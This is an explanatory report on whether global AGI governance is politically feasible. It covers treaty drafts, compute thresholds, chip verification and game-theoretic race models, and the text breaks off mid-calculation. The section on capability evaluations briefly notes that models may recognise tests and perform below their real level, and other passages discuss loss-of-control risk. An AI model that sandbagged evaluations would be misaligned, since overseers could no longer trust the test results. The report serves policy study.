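# Political feasibility of global AGI governance and its link to technical safety measures

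## What a global agreement on AGI would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers have proposed that states limit its development, or manage it jointly, by international agreement. Governments would have to want such an agreement and keep to it. Someone would also need technical methods for finding out what AI systems can do and who is building them.

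### Terms, and why the risk crosses borders

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and its meaning is still not settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. Expert surveys have often used a third standard, the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists alongside others. These differences would matter in a treaty, since a system with a weak long-term memory might pass the third standard and fail the second.

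Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the word in roughly this way. The word gained a second meaning in the United States when an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An American official who talks about rules for "super intelligence" may therefore mean rules for ordinary chatbots. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order left existing legal definitions alone for now, according to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey). Outside government, the word still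 typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the label moves to new models every few months. Compute means the chips developers use to train and run AI, and the calculations done on those chips. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The number of steps in a training run of 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros.

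A country that builds a powerful AI system gets much of the early benefit but bears only part of the danger. One reason is that people in other countries can use the model. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) points out that developers who publish their weights cannot monitor how people use the model or intervene when someone misuses it. A person in a third country could then use the model to attack a power grid or to get help with a pathogen, and neither harm would be confined to the country that trained it. The other reason is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it.

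*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from the premise that the important risks fall on all of humanity, including states that develop no AI. The MIRI draft reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, while *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) calls the likelihood of the worst outcomes unknown. If the premise is even roughly right, a government cannot protect its citizens from these risks by restraining only its own companies.

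### Four questions about political feasibility

Political feasibility is the chance that key states would adopt an agreement, join it, comply with it and keep it over time. A proposal can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Governments would adopt a global agreement on AGI only if they judged the danger greater than what they would give up, and they may expect to give up a lot. In the scenario Finke works through, the signatories believe that unrestricted AI would raise economic growth substantially and for a long time, but also that its risks are comparable to those of nuclear war in the 1960s. Leaders who expected the growth but did not believe the risks were that serious would have little reason to sign.

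A global agreement would have to include the states with large data centres, since a treaty among forty countries without them would change very little. Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO sign but some weaker states stay out. The problem arises if one of those weaker states buys enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, because it then catches up with the countries that stopped there.

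Finke argues that if the parties to an agreement cannot switch off each other's chips, their main reason to comply is that breaking it would damage their reputations. Doubts about compliance could also keep countries from joining at all. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, observes that countries might refuse to bind their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same.

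An agreement would have to remain effective as AI and governments' views of it change. A cap on training compute does not stop models from becoming more capable, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. A limit that looks safe when the agreement is signed may therefore permit a dangerous model some years later. Finke expects governments' views of AI to shift faster than their views in other fields, so that states will want a way out. Finke proposes requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This would give the remaining parties time to at least begin to respond.

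The four answers combine by multiplication:

P(success) = P(adopt) × P(join, given adoption) × P(comply, given both) × P(last, given all three)

If each of the four factors were, for illustration, 70%, their product would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. An agreement that looks fairly promising at every stage would still fail about three times out of four. A reliable way to detect cheating would raise the third factor, and probably the first two as well.

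People who call a treaty "infeasible" may mean that no government wants it now, or that it could not work even if governments wanted it. Philosophers have tried to separate these two meanings. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* describes a test, proposed by Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood in 2007, that counts something as feasible for an agent who would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. By that test, Australia could feasibly resettle refugees on its own soil, even if its government strongly opposes doing so, but could not feasibly eradicate recreational drugs. Southwood also gives a counterexample, in which a champion swimmer could easily save a drowning person but is so terrified of jellyfish that there is no prospect of them trying. A government whose economy depends on AI investment might be in the same position as the swimmer. A treaty also requires several governments to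 act together, which they may not be able to do even if each can do its part.

Lawford-Smith argues in *Understanding Political Feasibility* for treating feasibility as a matter of degree and for considering abilities people could acquire. For example, someone who speaks no Portuguese today can enrol in a class. States could similarly become able to check compliance with an AI treaty. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

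Technical studies usually assess only whether a scheme could work if governments wanted it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates the feasibility of various verification methods assuming political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and describes its assumptions as very optimistic. A "high" rating means that engineers basically know how to implement a method, not that political leaders would let them. The MIRI draft makes the same distinction about its own treaty, which it does not expect states to implement tomorrow.

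### From a political aim to a response

If governments agreed on the aim of "no dangerous system", they could not enforce it until lawyers had defined which systems and which harms count. Officials would also need a threshold, a measurable line above which a rule applies, because they cannot examine every model in the world. They would need a way to test or monitor the models above that line. Someone would then have to decide from the results whether a model meets the definition, and an authority would need the power to act on that decision, for example by blocking a release.

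A small difference in how countries count training compute can undermine an agreement. In a hypothetical case, countries A and B share an aim, a legal definition and a biology test, which both require for any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A counts only the initial training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. B also counts the later training that refines the model. A company in A uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the first stage and 4 × 10^25 on the second, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The model would need the test under B's rule but not under A's.

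| Link in the chain | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Political aim | No model that helps amateurs make biological weapons | Same |
| Legal definition | A model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen | Same |
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP of initial training | 10^26 FLOP of all training |
| Test | Shared biology test, required above the threshold | Same |
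| Finding | None, because the model is below the line and nobody tests it | The model gives substantial help |
| Response | None | Ban on the model |

Suppose country A applies an agreement's limit to models, while country B applies it to systems. B could accuse A of harbouring a banned system, and A could truthfully reply that no model in the country has crossed the line, without either having cheated. This mismatch is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. If the company that built the system has published the model's weights, B's ban achieves very little anyway.

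The two countries could repair the chain by agreeing on one way of counting. Alternatively, A could promise to act on B's findings, which would leave the national thresholds unchanged but require A to trust a foreign laboratory. At present, there is little to base either repair on. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but the United Nations panel notes that the companies set these thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation and no outside verification. The panel also found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions (states, parts of states or unions of states that can make and enforce their own rules).

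### What tests, monitoring and verification can observe

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Testers might ask it to find flaws in software, or compare how well novices plan a laboratory task with and without its help. Unlike counting chips, this observes behaviour directly, but it covers only the model that the developer hands over, under the conditions of the test. Outside evaluators generally get what Harack calls "black box" access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not inspect its weights or training data. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes the results less reliable. A high score on a test for a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the model has it, but a low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to draw it out, or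 that the model performed below its real level.

Monitoring is the continuing observation of chips, data centres, training runs or models in use. It can detect quantities and changes, such as a new building with a very large power supply or a sudden rise in suspicious requests to a chatbot. It is less effective at revealing purpose. A satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the machines inside are training a frontier model or serving customers. Once people run downloaded copies of a model on their own machines, the developer can no longer monitor how those copies are used.

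Verification is how one party establishes whether another is keeping an agreement, by comparing the results of tests and monitoring with what was promised. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on the subject lists the practical questions: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AIs can do. States can investigate some of this alone, through satellites and spies. Harack and colleagues consider such methods of limited use for learning what computations a rival is running, so the inspected state has to cooperate. They would build that cooperation around chips, which are physical objects and so easier to put under verifiable controls than data or algorithms. Showing that a state has no undeclared chips is harder than confirming what happens on those it has declared.

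Verification is a political problem as much as an engineering one, partly because a state that lets a rival inspect its data centres may expose military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues compare the parties' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint but neither commits to it for fear that the other will cheat. Verification that both sides can tolerate could allow a deal that would otherwise be impossible.

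### Who holds the levers in late 2026

An agreement would depend on very few actors. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Private firms built 91% of the notable models, so a government that signs a treaty is mostly promising how companies will behave.

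The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia in the United States designs the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. The panel lists all three steps among those where one supplier has at least 80% of the world market. The countries that host these firms are among the few that can slow another country's progress without its consent.

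The European Union trains few frontier models but is a large market. Bengio and colleagues report that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The code is not binding, but the signatures suggest that access to customers gives the EU some leverage over foreign firms. Most other countries have neither chips nor such a large market. Many also lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, so they could press for a treaty but would have to rely on others to check compliance.

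No single method can settle whether an agreement among these actors is feasible. Southwood notes that social science can test whether the parts of an institution are consistent with each other, whether it would be stable over time, and whether it is workable in practice. For AI, drafting a treaty can show whether a set of rules fits together, although the drafters may simply assume that governments are willing. Researchers can use formal models to work out when restraint would benefit states, given assumptions about what states want. Earlier treaties involved real rivals with real secrets, but mostly covered weapons that were easier to count than software. Surveys and role-play exercises give more direct evidence of what people want from AI, but participants make their choices when little is at stake. The diplomatic record helps correct for this because it shows what governments have formally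 endorsed. Legal texts and joint tests of models can help show whether two countries would translate an agreement's terms into technical measures in the same way. Engineers can test whether a monitoring device works on a bench. The enforcement of export controls on chips is the nearest thing so far to a trial of how such a device might fare against people with money and a motive to defeat it.

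## Agreements that have been written out in detail

Anyone drafting an agreement to limit dangerous AI has to specify who would approve a training run and what would happen to a country that refused to sign. A politician can call for limits without answering these questions, but the answers show what each party would have to give up. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, rests on a similar idea, which it calls scenario scrutiny. The project thinks most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed.

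Like the MIRI draft, two other plans are detailed enough to examine in this way. Forethought, a research organisation, outlined a treaty for a multinational project to build AGI. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China slow down together. No government has adopted any of the three plans, so they are better evidence of what signing would involve than of whether states would sign.

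### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition because neither could achieve much alone. The four drafters estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

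The two governments would sit on an Executive Council that acts only by unanimous consent. According to MIRI's summary, the council may never gain other members. Under the council, a technical body would track chips, inspect training runs and update definitions. Its director could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Under the treaty, developers could freely train models with less than 10^22 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to submit their code, data and an estimate of the compute, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run. The treaty would ban larger runs. It would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which refines an existing model. Without the post-training limit, a company could presumably keep improving a frontier model it had trained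 before the treaty began.

These limits are very low by current standards. The drafters estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the threshold for the ban. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, but companies could not train successors.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

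The treaty would also require owners to move any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of that size, so the rule would cover far more than big data centres.

The number makes more sense after working out what a hidden cluster of 16 chips could do. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data:

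16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

A cluster just inside the limit could therefore cross the monitoring threshold in less than three weeks without an inspector present. The chip limit protects the ban at 10^24 FLOP, because reaching that total would take the same cluster five years, and few people would run a secret project that long on ageing hardware. It protects the post-training limit less well, because the cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months. Someone who secretly linked ten such clusters could also reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. This is a good reason for the treaty to restrict research on distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites.

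Better algorithms would weaken all of these limits. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP at the start of the treaty would become much easier to train in secret:

| Years into the treaty | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | Chip limit that would give the original protection |
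|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months | 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days | 0.2 |

After four years, inspectors would need to monitor anything with a fifth of the computing power of one H100. That includes some home computers, by MIRI's figures. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer hardware and think it would be wrong to try. Progress could also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

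### Research limits, outsiders and the path to adoption

Because a cap on compute becomes less effective in this way, the treaty would also restrict research. States would control or prohibit work on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on more efficient AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Precedents include the "born secret" doctrine in American nuclear law, which treats some information as classified from the moment it exists.

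The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They expect verification to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. This looks like the weakest part of the treaty. A researcher can work out an algorithm on paper, and a government that wanted to cheat could hide a small team from inspectors. The team would eventually have to test the algorithm on chips, but the table suggests that a few years of secret progress would reduce the number of chips needed.

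Countries outside the treaty would first face export controls on chips, then sanctions and visa bans if they tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, members could launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities. Members would not have to take part in such measures but could not obstruct reasonable ones. By signing, a government would publicly accept that its partners might bomb a data centre in a country that had never agreed to the rules. Cooperative countries would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

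A state would have to give 12 months' notice to leave, compared with the four months that Finke proposes. During that year, the other parties could act to ensure that the departing state did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and the departing state would have to cooperate. This would make leaving openly unattractive, though a state that planned to cheat would have no reason to give notice.

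The drafters acknowledge the drawbacks. The world would forgo some benefits of AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would take losses. Governments could also misuse their new powers over computing and researchers, although the drafters think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. In 2025 they judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree, and in the conference version of July 2026 they still write that the political will does not exist.

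They propose that the two governments start small, by promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure and beginning to track their own chips. The governments would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test verification together only after that. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks, which would fit the first of these steps.

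Success with the early steps would be weak evidence that governments would accept the last one, since a government can open a hotline without giving up anything it values. Gradual adoption would also weaken the limits. By the drafters' own figures, if four years pass before the limits take effect, a training run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what would have taken about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Negotiators could lower the thresholds, but then many more computers would need monitoring.

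### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach. It proposes that a coalition of democracies build AGI, and later superintelligence, before anyone else does. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that a group of mostly Western governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

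The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence would make it easier for China to join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the threshold in MIRI's ban. Anyone who wanted to train a larger model would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to show that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research.

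Inside the project, companies would develop AI under contract, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. This would probably bring AGI sooner. The justification for accepting this is that the project would gain a large lead over competitors, which would let it stop for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing its position.

Each country's votes would be proportional to its equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes.

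The main proposal adds that two thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, must also agree to a major decision. The draft treaty text leaves this condition out, and working through the voting shares shows a problem that a statement of principle about sharing power would not have exposed. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. If the two-thirds threshold then applied only to those votes, the American share would be 52 ÷ 77, or about 67.5%, enough for the United States to take even major decisions by itself.

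The proposal also includes physical checks on the United States. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, and all the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, if technically feasible, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

In return the United States would share the cost, gain foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also apply pressure, for example by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or to sell them to China. The author admits that many of these threats are very unlikely today. They would become more credible if leaders expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, but the author thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something closer to electricity or the internet.

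### Plan A

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation and predicts only what would follow from its adoption. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race in which companies would otherwise have built superintelligence in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the scenario's American government makes only good decisions, while every other country has to behave believably. Of the four conditions whose probabilities were multiplied earlier, the scenario assumes American adoption and is meant to make the other three plausible.

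The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. The team estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement therefore has a deadline, so the two countries cannot simply stop and wait.

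The two countries set a shared ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models below the ceiling, and everyone publishes their AI research. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause when AI systems match the most brilliant people. They use those systems for research on alignment, which means getting AI to reliably pursue the goals people intend, and restart development towards superintelligence around 2040.

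MIRI's treaty would stop AI development much earlier than Plan A, before any AI can automate AI research. MIRI doubts that early AGI systems would be safe enough to do the alignment work, or capable enough to finish it quickly. If that is right, Plan A's pause would come at a dangerous point, because the plan relies on guarded data centres to contain systems that people do not fully trust. But if the AI Futures Project is right, MIRI's treaty would give up early AGI systems when they are the most useful research tool available.

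Plan A is also vague about how the two countries would settle disagreements. Each could destroy the other's computing power but would lose its own, which the scenario calls "mutually assured compute destruction". A critique on the GreaterWrong site, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has almost no rules for what happens before either side goes that far. When a Chinese company makes a risky discovery in the story, the two presidents bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban. The critic doubts that any state would put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. The danger would also be harder to confirm than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because experts might disagree for months about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

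A member of the Plan A team replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The team member also argued that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the current situation. That may be true, but it does not answer the critic's point that the missing rules could keep governments from signing. MIRI's treaty at least has a default, since a large training run cannot begin unless both countries approve it.

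The critique also raises a concern about ordinary people's privacy. Inspectors would be able to read what passes through AI systems, and services that guarantee not to keep user data could use only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. The scenario allows up to 100 billion H100-equivalents without that protection. The team member said the plan would still work with far more private computing, so the limit may be negotiable.

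### What the leading state would give up

| | MIRI | Forethought | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States gives up | Its lead, and new frontier models for possibly decades | Sole control of AGI, and half of the project's computing power | Its lead, secret AI research and sole control of its chips |
| What it keeps or gains | A veto over every major decision | A majority of votes and first call on chips | Frontier companies, and a check on China |
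| What China is offered | An equal veto and an end to the race | Membership without founder status | Equal standing and a way to catch up |
| What other countries are offered | Security and access to permitted AI | A share of profits, access to models and a promise to respect their sovereignty | Data centres, access to models and a share of the wealth from AI |

Forethought's terms would probably be the easiest for the United States to accept, since they would entrench its dominance, but they are the hardest for China. China would have to stop frontier training outside an American-led project or lose access to AI-related trade. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will reject any deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. MIRI and the AI Futures Project offer China equality, which makes their plans more attractive to Beijing but probably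 harder for Washington to accept.

These incentives depend on the size of the American lead. The AI Futures Project expects China to want a deal because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The GreaterWrong critique questions this, because China already leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation and may not see an eight-month gap in AI as a threat. The team member conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but added that the United States would then have more. A deal may therefore appeal most to both countries when neither is confident of winning, though whether they would then keep to it is a question for formal models.

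Domestic politics could also prevent an agreement. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post that the scenario seems to require American leaders to accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by about 2028, and that leaders who did accept it might simply take over the AI companies. None of the three plans explains in detail how politicians would come to accept this view. All three are designed to be ready if a crisis or a shift in opinion changes politicians' minds.

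### The case for putting resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question whether slowing AI should be the main defence. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. With Bommasani, they now recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society would need protections that work even when dangerous tools are in circulation.

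This approach has a large political advantage because a government can secure its hospitals' software or improve its disease surveillance without a rival's consent. The work also remains useful if a treaty later collapses. Resilience does not depend on a compute threshold that becomes less effective each year.

The MIRI drafters would probably reply as they did to a similar objection in 2025. They argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defence eventually wins, AI may be able to attack systems before anyone has secured them. They also think superintelligence could create new kinds of weapon, and consider it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They give no calculation for that judgement, but one such technology would be enough to support their argument.

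The two sides partly agree. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, and MIRI's summary lists resilient infrastructure among the things a halt would give the world time to build. They disagree mainly about how fast the danger could arrive. Kapoor and colleagues point to a test in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents, which suggests that AI could not yet conduct open-ended research on its own. The result is evidence against imminent runaway AI progress, but it applies only to the models they tested, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

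The argument about slow institutions is more convincing for some risks than for others. A hospital may need years to adopt a new AI system, which gives regulators time to notice problems, but a small group that wants to make a pathogen does not have to wait for any institution to change.

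## Formal models of racing and restraint

The three plans describe what governments would sign but explain less about why a government would comply when it could gain by cheating. Researchers study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They assign each outcome a payoff and work out which choices are stable, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. The conclusions are only as reliable as the payoffs, which nobody has measured for AGI.

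### Two ways to describe a race

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates that view with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
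|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust would not help, because A would want to race even if it were certain that B would not.

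Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They lower the payoff when both countries race, because a race would leave less time for safety research and make war more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else when rivals might steal its model or follow close behind. They raise the payoff for joint restraint because cooperation would limit the risks of AI without making war more likely.

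| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. A now does best by holding back if B holds back, and by racing if B races. Both countries prefer joint restraint, but each fears being the only one to stop. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then A should hold back when

5p ≥ 3p + 1 × (1 − p), which means p ≥ 1/3

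Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat only the order of the payoffs as meaningful, so the one-third threshold is not an estimate. If stopping alone gave A −5 instead of 0, the order would be the same, but A would need to be 75% sure that B would stop too. Verification could help most directly here, by giving A a reason to be more confident that B will stop.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure. This conclusion is largely built into the formula, which has no term for a catastrophe that would hurt both countries. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate danger while loss of control lies in the future, and some governments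 may well think that way.

The choice between the two games therefore depends on how much a government wants to win and how much it fears a disaster. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on chips with built-in compliance checks, put this into one condition. They set the value of joint restraint at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. An agreement is then stable if

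(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (first cheater's chance of winning) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first country to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56%. That leaves little room, because a cheater would have about a 50% chance even if its rival noticed at once. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their scale makes cheating look less attractive than it might be, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than face extinction.

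### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Inspections give rivals information about each other, but an early model of an AI race suggests that this might not help. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

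A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if a rival's AI works. How much it gets in that last case depends on enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with a maximum capability of 2:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
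| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race between two teams is usually more dangerous when each knows the other's capability as well as its own, which they call the curse of too much information. Teams with this knowledge cut corners on safety whenever their capabilities are close. Without it, they cut corners when they are weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both are weak, which happens less often. When enmity and maximum capability are both low, however, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities. More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster rises from 0% to 60%.

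The stronger team in this model always wins if both take the same precautions, which is unrealistic for research that depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a measure of how decisive a small lead is. A team that leads by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time at a decisiveness of 6, and more than 99% of the time at 50. In their main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the safety gained when teams learn that one is far ahead and race less hard outweighs the danger added when they learn that the race is close.

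Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would presumably have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, instead intensified competition by publicly showing that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. President Eisenhower then sped up an American satellite programme that had not been a priority. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they do not test it.

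Teams in these models have no agreement and use whatever they learn about each other to compete, so the results do not mean that inspections are a bad idea. They do give a reason to doubt that transparency is always a safe first step. Two governments that opened their laboratories to each other before agreeing on limits might find that they were almost level. If they also believed that a few months' lead would be decisive, they could both become less careful.

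### The four worlds of Roussel and colleagues

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice that a government could announce, which is to race towards superintelligence or to pause. They assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they draw loosely from expert surveys, and that a country that pauses has none. Four quantities then determine what each country should do:

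- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control is measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1, and can be much larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty weakens the link between being ahead and winning.

The appendix gives formulas for the cost of lost control at which a country should stop racing. The simplest case has two equally capable countries, a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If A races while B pauses, A gains speed and its chance of winning rises to

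1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.818

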